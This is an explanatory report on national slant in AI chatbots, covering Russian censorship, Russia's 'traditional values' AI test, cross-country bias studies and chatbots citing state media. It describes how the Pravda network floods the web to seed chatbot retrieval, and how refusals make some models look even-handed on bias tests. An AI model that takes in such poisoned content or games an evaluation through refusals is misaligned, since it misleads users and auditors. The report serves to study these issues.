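Refusing to answer questions about the war limits a company's legal risk. It also helps the state by keeping a Russian product from contradicting the official account and, in English, by giving foreign journalists nothing embarrassing to quote. But a refusal persuades nobody, and it gives curious users a reason to ask elsewhere. According to Meduza, the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport said on 2 December 2026 that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models.

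When YandexGPT refused to describe the war, its stock reply sent users to Yandex's search engine. Nilsson-Julien writes that state censorship heavily influences the results there, so users could still end up reading state media. GigaChat's stock reply offered no such link.

A chatbot that argues the state's position helps the state more, if people believe it. Alice can give the official account in a private conversation, without a state broadcaster's logo to put readers on guard. Its audience could also grow, since Russia's digital ministry has discussed making phone suppliers install Yandex's AI on every device they import, according to The Moscow Times' *Власти задумали устанавливать на все поступающие в Россию смартфоны нейросеть* (2026). None of these tests measured whether Alice changes minds, and many of its users have already heard the same claims on television.

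### A values test for Russian models

In July 2026, Russia's parliament passed a law that creates two categories of large AI models. A "sovereign" model must be developed and fully controlled by a Russian company, while a "national" model may include foreign open-source components. Both must comply with Russian law and "traditional" moral and spiritual values, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (Гончарук, 2026) reports that Putin signed the law later that month.

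The requirements for these two categories take effect on 1 March 2027, so they can't have caused the behaviour described above. The values test is voluntary, though BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* explains that passing it can lead to state support and public contracts. The pressure to take the test could still grow, because the law lets the government require state information systems and other sensitive sectors to use only sovereign and national models.

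A draft decree published in November 2026 sets out how the test would work, according to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would run it at public expense. Developers would have to disclose the model's architecture and size, prove that its servers are in Russia and give the institute unlimited API access. The institute would compare the model's answers with reference data, partly by using other models as judges.

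Russia wants AI models to reflect values including patriotism, "service to the Fatherland", collectivism and "historical memory", according to dev.ua's *Russia wants to create a "sovereign" AI with "correct" values*. The digital ministry is drafting the criteria with the FSB, Russia's security service, and testers would use trick prompts to see whether a model departs from its approved answers. The Ukrainian site attributes this to the Center for Countering Disinformation, a Ukrainian government body with an obvious interest in the subject. "Historical memory" is probably the value most relevant to the war, since Moscow presents the invasion as a continuation of the Soviet fight against Nazism.

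CNews' *«Яндекс» создает тест для проверки ИИ на соответствие духовно-нравственным ценностям* (2026) reports that Yandex has presented the government with a concept for the test dataset, so it may help design the test its own models would take. The draft decree also provides for publishing the questions and updating them no more than once a year, which would make it easy to train a model on them. The treatment of refusals matters more for users. If a refusal counts as compliant, Yandex can pass with the strategy Kraynov defended in 2024. If the graders expect an answer that matches the reference text, models that refuse will fail, and it will be safer for them to argue for the position in that text.

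Putin said that a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly suggests those values to other people, so Russia must control the behaviour of its own models, according to TV Rain. His reasoning resembles Western researchers' worry about state media in training text. But a Russian company could build a "national" model on an open Chinese one and import some of its taboos.

Officials have also announced models with an explicitly patriotic purpose. In July 2025, Sergei Glazyev, the secretary of the Union State of Russia and Belarus, described a joint system based on "traditional values" that would provide "objective information", and warned that American and Chinese models could manipulate young people, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus to Develop AI Rooted in Traditional Values* (2025). In November 2026, the education minister, Sergei Kravtsov, promised schools Russia's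 "first sovereign" AI, with "verified, reliable" information, by the end of the school year. He did not name its developers or say how much it would cost, according to The Moscow Times' *«Такой нет в мире». В России для школ готовят «суверенную» нейросеть* (2026).

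## Do American, European and other models favour their own side too?

No American or European law prescribes how a chatbot describes the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. If models from those countries favour their own side, the cause must be less direct than in Russia or China, such as the news in their training text or the views of the people who tuned them. Bladon and Bent found that tuning made Western models less favourable to China but did not clearly make them favour their own countries, and other tests had similar results. American models often produce unfavourable answers about governments that Washington distrusts, but there is little evidence that they favour the United States itself.

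### Nineteen models on 3,991 people

The widest comparison is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026), which tested 19 models on 3,991 political figures, including politicians and activists. The researchers gave each model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", in each of the UN's six official languages that it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked it to rate the writer's apparent opinion of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude, for example, rated its description of Snowden neutral.

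The researchers converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1. They also tagged each person with the causes he or she supported or opposed, using 61 tags adapted from a scheme for coding party manifestos. A model's average rating for critics of the European Union, for example, shows how favourably it describes them.

Open requests have an advantage over questionnaires because they are closer to what users type. But each model rated its own responses, so two models could give identical texts different scores. For example, one might rate a flattering description of a general as neutral, while another rates the same description as positive.

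The answers varied with both the language and the developer's region. The dimension that best separated the answers ran from progressive and pluralist to conservative and nationalist, and accounted for 55 percent of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end. Western models also described people associated with human rights, equality and minorities more favourably than other models did. Two models made for Arabic speakers, Jais from the UAE and Silma from Saudi Arabia, were at the conservative extreme, but two models are too few to generalise about the region.

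American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favorable mainly toward Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison combines the effects of language and developer. The regional averages don't fully separate these effects either, because the models supported different languages and each region's average therefore covers a different mix.

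The American models also differed from one another. In English, Google's Gemini described people associated with inclusion and sustainability more favourably, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Meta's models resembled Gemini, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's resembled Grok.

The paper's title overstates its evidence. Buyl and colleagues did not measure any creator's ideology, and they write that they did not aim to identify causes. The models they tested date from late 2024, and a company can change a model's politics with its next release.

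### The same policy with a different sponsor

Source deference needs a different test, because a model can describe politicians evenly and still give one government's claims more weight than another's. *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested something close to this by asking four models to rate two policy proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared online platform for customs paperwork and one for a shared platform for reporting cyberattacks. The versions of each proposal differed only in the last sentence, which named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter. Each model rated each version ten times with only a number and ten times with a number and a short reason.

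The table shows the average rating over both proposals, with the number-only result first and the result with reasons second:

| Model | US | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
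| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

The three American models rated proposals with Chinese or Russian support well below those with American or European support. They rated US and EU proposals almost the same, so their preference wasn't limited to their own country. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, hardly distinguished between sponsors when it gave only a number. When it also had to give reasons, it rated China's proposals 13 points below America's, the opposite of a home bias.

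In the stated reasons, Western support counted as a sign of credibility and Chinese or Russian support as a warning. DeepSeek wrote that Russia's backing "may signal ulterior motives". A stated reason may not be what caused the score, though, and DeepSeek's results show that asking for a reason can change the score.

Some distrust of a sponsor is reasonable. Russia and China have both run well-documented hacking campaigns, and a database of cyberattack reports would be useful to an attacker. Claude's scores fit this reasoning. Claude scored the customs platform only 1 point lower with Russian support than with American support, but it scored the cyberattack platform about 29 points lower.

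Russian support lowered Gemini's scores for both platforms by about 49 points, even though one would simplify export forms and the other was more dangerous. This looks more like a general bias against Russian support than an assessment of risk.

Even Claude's pattern may be slanted. American agencies also collect vast amounts of foreign data, as Snowden's leaks showed, yet the models mostly treated American support as reassuring. A model that applied one standard would bring up data access for every major intelligence power, even if it then judged Russia the most dangerous. The answer also depends on who is asking, since an official in Brazil may rank these risks differently from one in Estonia.

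Chupilkin's experiment included a sponsor in every version, so it can't show whether the models penalise China and Russia or reward the US and the EU. It also included no other countries. Adding India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia would show whether the models treat only particular rivals of the West less favourably, or any government outside it.

### Countries that trade places

Many conflicts don't divide neatly into the West and its rivals. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 61 scenarios about possible international crimes. Each model saw every scenario twice, the second time with the two countries' roles reversed, and had to classify the act under the law, rate its severity, or argue for one side. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each pair of responses from 0 to 15 for unequal treatment and named the country treated more favourably.

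Every model treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than invented or uncontested ones. But most of the measured difference was ordinary inconsistency. On a sample of scenarios about real disputes, just rewording the opening line produced an average score of 2.5, and swapping the countries raised it to 3.8.

The next table pools all seven models. The first percentage is the named country's share of wins among comparisons with a clear winner. The last column shows how that share changed in a small subset when the researchers hid the countries' names from Claude.

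| Pair | Better treated | Share | Names visible → hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Israel | 89% | 87% → 64% |
| Russia–Ukraine | Ukraine | 86% | 82% → 72% |
| China–United States | United States | 76% | 79% → 54% |
| India–Pakistan | India | 72% | 61% → 67% |
| Israel–Palestine | Israel | 58% | 69% → 36% |
| United States–Canada | United States | 72% | 76% → 38% |
| Aurelia–Ferrum (both invented) | Aurelia | 76% | 82% → 50% |

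The preferences for Israel over Iran and for Ukraine over Russia are large. The preference for India over Pakistan is no larger than the one for Aurelia over Ferrum, two countries that don't exist, so it is weak evidence of slant. The direction of the preference between Israel and Palestine is unreliable, because it reversed when the judge was questioned in a different way. Several preferences shrink when the names are hidden from Claude. This could be because Claude has its own views about these countries, or because grading fairly requires knowing which country is which.

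The table combines results from three American, three Chinese and one French model, so it can't show what the American models do on their own. The clearest result by developer is that the two Qwen models were much less even in scenarios involving China than in others. No other model showed a comparable difference.

Unequal treatment isn't always unfair. When the scenario had Yemen drop a 2,000-pound bomb, a Qwen model's answer included the objection that Yemen's forces don't have such bombs. Its answer about Saudi Arabia included no such objection. The objection favours Yemen, but it rests on a checkable claim about military capacity. A difference between two answers from France's Mistral is harder to defend. Genocide came up when the scenario had Azerbaijan abduct Armenian children to use as soldiers, but not when it had Armenia do the same to Azerbaijani children.

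The other work on Gaza is indirect. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examined short stories that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote about people of different nationalities. War was often present in the Palestinian stories, as when an army patrol interrupts an olive harvest, while in the Israeli ones it was more often history, distant news or a metaphor. Readers could disagree about which side this difference in framing helps.

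No study seems to have compared American models' accounts of Gaza, Iran or Kashmir with American, Israeli, Arab, Iranian, Indian and Pakistani news using one codebook. Abboud and colleagues use hypothetical scenarios with invented place names, so they test attitudes to countries, not accounts of these wars.

### The language of the aggressor

To find out whom models regard as an aggressor, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, asked eight models, in 17 languages, to translate a recipe into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming a language. For almost every model and term, the most common choice other than English was Russian. This was also true of the four Chinese models, so their choices don't follow China's official position on the war in Ukraine. No model defaulted to its own developer's language.

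The models also usually chose Russian when the request was in Armenian or Azerbaijani, although Armenia and Azerbaijan have recently fought each other. They may have picked the most prominent language that fits the region, not the one a speaker would mean. Gorovaia and colleagues warn against treating the choice as a political statement, and the test adds little evidence for or against national loyalty.

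### Differences within one country

For *What does AI think about Ukraine*, Texty had 27 open models answer 2,803 multiple-choice questions in English. Each question had four options, which Texty labelled pro-Ukrainian, "Western neutrality", Russian propaganda, and ignorant or dismissive. Models from Canada chose the pro-Ukrainian option 30.8 percent of the time, compared with 26.7 percent for models from France, 25.4 percent for the US and 22.1 percent for China. These averages can hide large differences between models from the same country.

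The highest- and lowest-scoring countries are less than 9 points apart, while Microsoft's models alone differ by more than 20. Two versions of Phi-4 scored around 40 percent, and a third, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, was in a group that scored between 7 and 18 percent. Knowing a model's country therefore does little to help a user predict how it will answer.

The scores are also hard to interpret because random guessing would yield 25 percent, close to several of the national averages. A model can score low because it failed to answer sensibly, not because it favoured Russia. Texty acknowledges that its pro-Ukrainian options sometimes used emotional wording, which may have made models that tend towards a measured tone less likely to choose them.

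A model's nationality depended partly on how it was labelled. The "Canada" group consisted of three models from one company, Cohere. Texty counted MamayLM, which a Bulgarian institute adapted from Google's Gemma for Ukrainian, as American, but counted a DeepSeek model built on Meta's Llama as Chinese.

### Models from Korea, Japan, India and elsewhere

The one direct test of Korean and Japanese models is *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025), which asked small models from Korea, Japan, China and the US about four East Asian disputes, in four languages and four question formats. The disputes concerned two groups of islands, the legacy of an ancient kingdom, and Japan's wartime sexual slavery of Korean women.

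In the three disputes involving Korea, the Korean model, Bllossom, favoured Korea in 31 of 48 answers and the other country in 6, and the rest were neutral or unusable. The Japanese model, from Rakuten, was split between the Korean and Japanese positions and did not favour Japan in its island dispute with China. The Chinese model, an early Qwen, favoured China in 14 of 32 answers about China's disputes and the other side in 11. Only the Korean model clearly favoured its own country, and one small model is too little evidence to generalise about Korean developers. Its answers siding with Korea on sexual slavery may also reflect the historical evidence rather than national bias.

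Newer work on Korean models addresses other questions. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tests cultural fit and safety, and *North or South?* (2026) tests knowledge of North Korea.

India's government wants homegrown AI "aligned with national priorities", according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). The evidence on how Indian models handle politics comes from journalists. The Telegraph Online asked the Indian chatbot Krutrim why India's press freedom ranking had slipped under Narendra Modi, and which criminal charges Home Minister Amit Shah had been cleared of. Krutrim answered both questions with the same apology. Lingua Sinica's *Leapfrogging to Autocratic AI* describes a version of DeepSeek that an Indian company adapted to censor anti-government content. These reports show that some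 blocking happened, but not how common it is.

There seems to be no systematic audit of Indian models on Kashmir, Israeli models on Gaza or Iran, or Gulf models on any war. Buyl and colleagues included the Israeli model Jamba as well as Jais and Silma, but asked them only about people. Ukrainian models have had only small tests, including the one in which Lapa unexpectedly supported Ukraine less than its Russian-tuned counterpart did.

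### Should a model be neutral?

Some of the disagreement over these results is about what an unslanted answer would be. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, a European Leadership Network commentary, Samokhodskyi (2026) accepts that chatbots should be neutral on contested policies such as taxes and immigration. But he argues that Russia's role as the aggressor in Ukraine is a fact, which the European Court of Human Rights, UN investigations and independent journalists have documented. On this view, an answer like Grok's, which treated who provoked the war as a matter of perspective, creates doubt where the evidence is clear.

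He found such false balance in 5 to 19 percent of answers, depending on the American chatbot. All four chatbots were at least 86 percent accurate, so he apparently counted at least one answer as both accurate and falsely balanced, which means his complaint is partly about framing.

Buyl and colleagues decline to call any model neutral or biased, because they regard neutrality as a cultural idea. Co-author Tijl De Bie says in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". He compares models to newspapers and would rather prevent monopolies than have regulators enforce a correct position. If an auditor treats the views of Western institutions as neutral, anyone who disagrees with them will look biased.

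The choice of what counts as neutral can be hard to notice. The coding rules in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) include an example of neutral reporting that cites the Gaza Health Ministry for the Palestinian death toll in a war between Israel and "the territory's Hamas rulers". Some Israelis would object to relying on a ministry that Hamas runs, and some Palestinians would object that the sentence leaves out who killed these people. Governments also dispute what counts as neutral. Nover's *A warning from India* reports that an Indian minister accused Google's Gemini of breaking the law after it cited experts' views of Modi's policies.

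The argument about false balance is strongest on established facts. Russian forces killed civilians in Bucha, and presenting this as one opinion among several is wrong in any country. De Bie's point about emphasis doesn't justify such an answer. The same standard has to apply to facts that embarrass the West, such as Iraq's lack of the weapons stockpiles that Washington cited before invading in 2003. Who "provoked" the war in Ukraine is a harder question than who invaded. A good answer can state plainly that Russia invaded and then report the dispute about its motives.

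Legal judgements, such as whether Israel has committed genocide in Gaza, are harder to audit. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), which takes one side of that dispute, cites reports from Amnesty International, the Israeli group B'Tselem, a UN special rapporteur and the International Association of Genocide Scholars. Israel rejects the charge, and none of these bodies is a court. An audit would take a side if it scored "yes" as anti-Israeli bias or "no" as denial. An auditor who accepts UN investigators' findings on Ukraine also needs a reason to dismiss their findings on Gaza. The objection to a single baseline is convincing here, and the dispute doesn't simply divide the West from everyone else, since Amnesty is based in London. An auditor can still check whether a model is consistent without deciding the case, as Abboud and colleagues did when they swapped Armenia and Azerbaijan.

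When a model predicts something, such as whether Russia will capture a city by March, no fact exists yet, so giving both possibilities isn't false balance. Researchers can later check the forecast against events, which gives them a baseline that doesn't depend on anyone's institutions. If a model's forecasts of Russian captures are consistently too high, it is wrong from any perspective. The distrust in Chupilkin's experiment also includes a prediction that Chinese or Russian support makes misuse more likely. Researchers could compare that prediction with what happened to real platforms with different sponsors.

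### What developers measure

In late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both published methods for measuring political bias. According to Abboud and colleagues, the general standard is that a model should apply comparable accuracy, helpfulness and scrutiny to competing viewpoints. Anthropic compares Claude's responses to paired prompts, and both companies use a language model as a judge. Abboud and colleagues object that such tests often miss subtle differences in wording, argument and legal standards.

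Anthropic has reported a score of 94 percent for even-handedness, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That score measures how equally a model treats political viewpoints, so it doesn't show whether the model treats countries equally. Osmonbekov also describes a test in which Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten commercial models, nearly all of them American, to criticize governments. The models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about five freer countries.

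Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested protest flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but refused every one against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. This is the opposite of favouring its own government, but not all American models follow the same pattern. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, and an older Gemini model refused most often when the requests were about people from the US and other rich countries.

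American models rate a proposal lower because China supports it, yet some refuse to help a user criticise China's leader. When Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused to help with a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, its reply said such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal" in China, although the testers were in Australia.

Refusals can also make a model look better than it is on tests of even-handedness, as they can in CAISI's count of talking points. In Abboud and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score for unequal treatment, but it refused 21 percent of the prompts about real disputes. When it refused one version of a scenario, it usually refused the other too, and the scoring counts two refusals as equal treatment.

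## Whose news do chatbots rely on when they search the web?

Many of the tests so far measured what models had learned in training, but popular chatbots also search the web. Searching could correct a national slant by bringing in other accounts, or add one if most of the results come from a single country's press.

### From a question to a citation

In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets claimed that Ukraine had done it. If a user asks a chatbot why Ukraine bombed the monastery, the chatbot turns the question into one or more short search engine queries, such as "monastery bombing Ukraine June 2026", which the user may never see. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, sometimes combine the results of several related searches, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

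The search engine returns a ranked list of pages. Software opens some of them and picks out the passages that best match the question, often by comparing embeddings. The model receives the question and those passages, writes an answer that mostly paraphrases them, and adds links. The linked page doesn't always support the sentence next to it. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources.

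The company that trains a chatbot doesn't necessarily control how its search results are ranked. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, reports that Claude uses the search engine Brave, Gemini uses Google's own index, and ChatGPT has used a mix of Bing and Google. Two American chatbots may therefore rely on different news because they use different search engines, regardless of how they were trained.

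A country's media can gain influence at several points in this process. A query in Turkish mostly matches pages in Turkish, and the earlier research that Li and colleagues review found that retrieval systems favour pages in the query's language or in languages with plenty of text online. Free access also matters. FDD cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71 percent of major news sites barred AI systems from fetching their pages for use in answers, which is separate from blocking the crawlers that collect training text. State outlets seldom put up such barriers, so controlled outlets probably make up a growing share of search results, as they do of web crawls.

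Publishing more helps an outlet because ten articles on a subject have more chances to match a query than one. It helps most on subjects nobody else has written about. Researchers call these subjects data voids, where a search finds little or no reliable information and whoever has published something gets the top result by default.

### One country's state media at a time

Li and colleagues tested how much the retrieved pages matter by controlling which ones a model could read. They used BorderLines, a set of 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question asks which claimant a territory belongs to, and the model has to pick one. The questions are asked in English and in the claimants' languages, so the one about Crimea is asked in English, Russian and Ukrainian.

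For each question, the team retrieved the articles in WorldStateMedia whose embeddings were closest to it. In one condition, the articles came only from the country associated with the question's language, so models asked a question in Russian received only Russian state media. In another, the articles came from all the claimants' state media, pooled together. The team ran both conditions twice, once with articles in English, which are aimed mainly at foreigners, and once with articles in other languages, which are aimed mainly at readers at home. For comparison, the models also answered with no documents and with Wikipedia articles. The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Cohere's Command-R 35B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

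The main measure compares a model's answers in different languages. Wikipedia supplies the reference answer for each territory, and the researchers calculate how often the model agrees with it:

gap = (agreement in the controlling country's language − agreement in the other claimants' languages) / agreement in the other claimants' languages

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with Wikipedia 80 percent of the time when it answers in the languages of the countries that control the territories, and 40 percent of the time when it answers in the other claimants' languages. The gap is (80 − 40) / 40, or 100 percent.

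The gap was widest when the models read English-language articles from a single country, exceeding 100 percent for Llama and Command-R. Models asked a question in Arabic or Spanish gave more polarised answers, on average, when they read that country's English-language state media than when they read its articles in its own language.

The paper's abstract describes this as a shift towards the claims of the country whose media the model read. That is the most natural explanation, because each language came with its own country's press. But the measure doesn't count how many answers changed sides. The gap would also widen if a model answered more erratically in the languages of the countries that don't control the territory. Because the gap is a ratio, agreement rates of 20 and 10 percent produce the same gap as rates of 80 and 40 percent.

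Articles written for foreigners had the largest effect. To explain this, Li and colleagues suggest that state media may argue a territorial claim harder in English, and that models may absorb a slant more readily from English text. They leave measuring the two effects to later work. Translating the English articles into the language of the question and rerunning the test would help separate them.

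Compared with using one country's media, pooling the claimants' media made answers more consistent across languages and narrowed the gap for every model and both kinds of articles. But it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. The researchers call this measure factuality, which overstates what it shows. Across the 16 combinations of model and state media setting, retrieval lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8, raised it in 2 and made little difference in 6. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in seven of eight settings, as one would expect.

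Since the models and questions stayed the same, the change in documents must have caused the differences. This makes the experiment better evidence of influence than any count of citations. But ordinary search engines don't limit a question in Russian to Russian state media, and the models date from 2024. The one-country condition is closest to real searches in languages such as Uyghur or Belarusian, where state outlets publish a large share of all web pages.

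### Citing a source and endorsing it

With real search engines, the effect is harder to isolate, so researchers usually count the links. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue did this for 300 chatbot responses and found that 18 percent cited sources tied to the Russian state. In the test, described in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the institute asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about five subjects related to the war in Ukraine: NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes. It asked three questions on each subject, in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. One was neutral, one assumed a pro-Russian view, and one, labelled malicious in the report, demanded evidence for such a view. One malicious question asked for sources about "Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks or assassinations".

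The institute counted Russian state media such as RT, sites linked to the intelligence services and sites known from covert operations, many of them under EU sanctions. The citation rate was 11 percent for neutral questions, 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for malicious ones. It was higher for questions about recruitment than for questions about refugees. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of questions, two-thirds of which deliberately leaned towards Russia. ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources, and nearly three times as many for malicious questions as for neutral ones. Gemini cited the fewest and sometimes declined to answer.

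The language of the question made little difference. Russian sources appeared in 12 of 60 responses each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Russian sources cited in Spanish and Italian responses were mostly in English. For example, when asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an obscure Azerbaijani site had reposted. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that state media in English matters well beyond English-speaking countries.

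These figures count citations whether or not the chatbot agrees with the source. A chatbot may cite the Russian foreign ministry to report Russia's position, and readers who want to know that position are better off with the original source. The Azerbaijani repost is more worrying because it appeared among verified sources and its web address didn't include RT's name, so a user could easily take it for independent confirmation.

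FDD reported a much higher figure, finding what it calls state-aligned propaganda in 57 percent of responses. In October and November 2025, it asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, each ending with an instruction to cite sources. Most of the difference comes from FDD's definition, which includes Qatar's Al Jazeera, a network the chatbots cited 52 percent of the time. State Media Monitor also classes Al Jazeera as controlled, but that doesn't make every article propaganda. FDD's figures for Russian outlets are closer to the institute's. Kremlin-aligned outlets such as TASS and the Pravda network appeared in responses to 20 percent of the neutral questions about Ukraine.

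FDD also argues that the cited pages are often more extreme than the answers. In its main example, ChatGPT wrote that Israel controlled "more than 50%" of Gaza and linked to pages with figures of 70 and 81 percent. But 70 percent is more than 50, and the 81 percent figure also includes areas under displacement orders, so the pages don't contradict the answer. FDD still seems right that an answer can be milder than its sources, and counting links wouldn't show this.

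A chatbot's answer can also be less accurate than the sources it cites. In October 2023, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues carried out one of the first audits of this kind, on Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat (*Stochastic lies*, 2024). They entered 28 prompts about the war in Ukraine four times in each chatbot and compared the answers with a baseline set by three experts. The answers fully matched the baseline 73 percent of the time for Bard, 64 percent for Perplexity and 56 percent for Bing Chat. Yet less than 1 percent of Perplexity's references were to sources directly affiliated with the Kremlin, while about 60 percent were mainly to Western media and non-governmental organisations.

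The researchers suggest that the models sometimes repeated a false claim from an article that debunked it but left out the debunking, so the answer would attribute Moscow's claim to Reuters. Uncertainty about the facts also explains some of the shortfall. One prompt asked how many Russian soldiers had died, and the experts' own range was 120,000 to 240,000. All three products have changed a great deal since the audit, so its percentages don't describe their current performance, but it is still a good reason not to judge an answer by its list of links.

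### Chatbots against ordinary search

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested whether users would do better with an ordinary search engine than with a chatbot, a comparison none of these audits made. They chose 15 false stories that had first appeared since December 2025 and came from Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard put the 30 questions, in English, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR ran them through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex.

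An answer counted as a debunking if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed the monastery. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT questioned the source of the numbers instead of deferring to it, warning that they seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

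The comparison with search engines counted only complete failures. An answer failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while AI summaries above the search results failed more often. The standard was lenient towards search engines, because a page with one good link passed even though a real user might not have clicked on it. It was also lenient towards chatbots, because an answer that repeated the story and then added a doubt didn't count as a complete failure.

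Meta AI gave such an answer about a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had published nothing of the kind. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video impersonating the magazine. The answer mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph.

Google's AI Overviews debunked the stories most of the time, and Bing's summaries usually failed to, with DuckDuckGo's in between. Google produced a summary for all but three questions and Bing for fewer than half, so the products weren't answering the same set. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

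Both kinds of AI answer cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them. The chatbots' advantage therefore probably comes from how the model uses the pages, such as by identifying claims that can be traced only to Chinese state media, rather than from finding better ones. Claude was partly an exception, because its failed answers contained state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Those sources may have caused the errors, or few other outlets may have covered the stories it got wrong.

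Fifteen stories are too few to rank the chatbots. NewsGuard's business benefits from concern about false claims, which makes a mostly reassuring result more credible. But the test was only in English, and it used only plainly false claims, so it didn't measure framing.

### The Pravda network

Some Russian text on the web may be there mainly for machines to read. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network as a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* notes that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder.

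The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, drew that conclusion in February 2025. The next month, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's description of the network as "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots. The practice became known as LLM grooming.

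Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute this account. They object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full prompts or coding rules, used obscure prompts meant to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. In April 2025, they ran their own test, entering 13 prompts in ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site.

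The citations depended heavily on how obscure the claim was:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Responses | Responses citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media have debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Prompts from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the Pravda network because of data voids, topics on which reliable sources are scarce, and not because its operators have successfully manipulated the chatbots. They argue that if the network had manipulated the models, its links should turn up for all kinds of prompts.

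That prediction is too strong, because an operator who floods the web can expect to be cited only on topics that few other sources cover. A moderately successful seeding campaign would therefore also produce the pattern in the table. The researchers accept that someone could target these data voids on purpose, but they argue that Pravda republishes everything, whether or not Western media have covered it, instead of concentrating on obscure subjects. But republishing everything also fills the voids, even if nobody has identified them.

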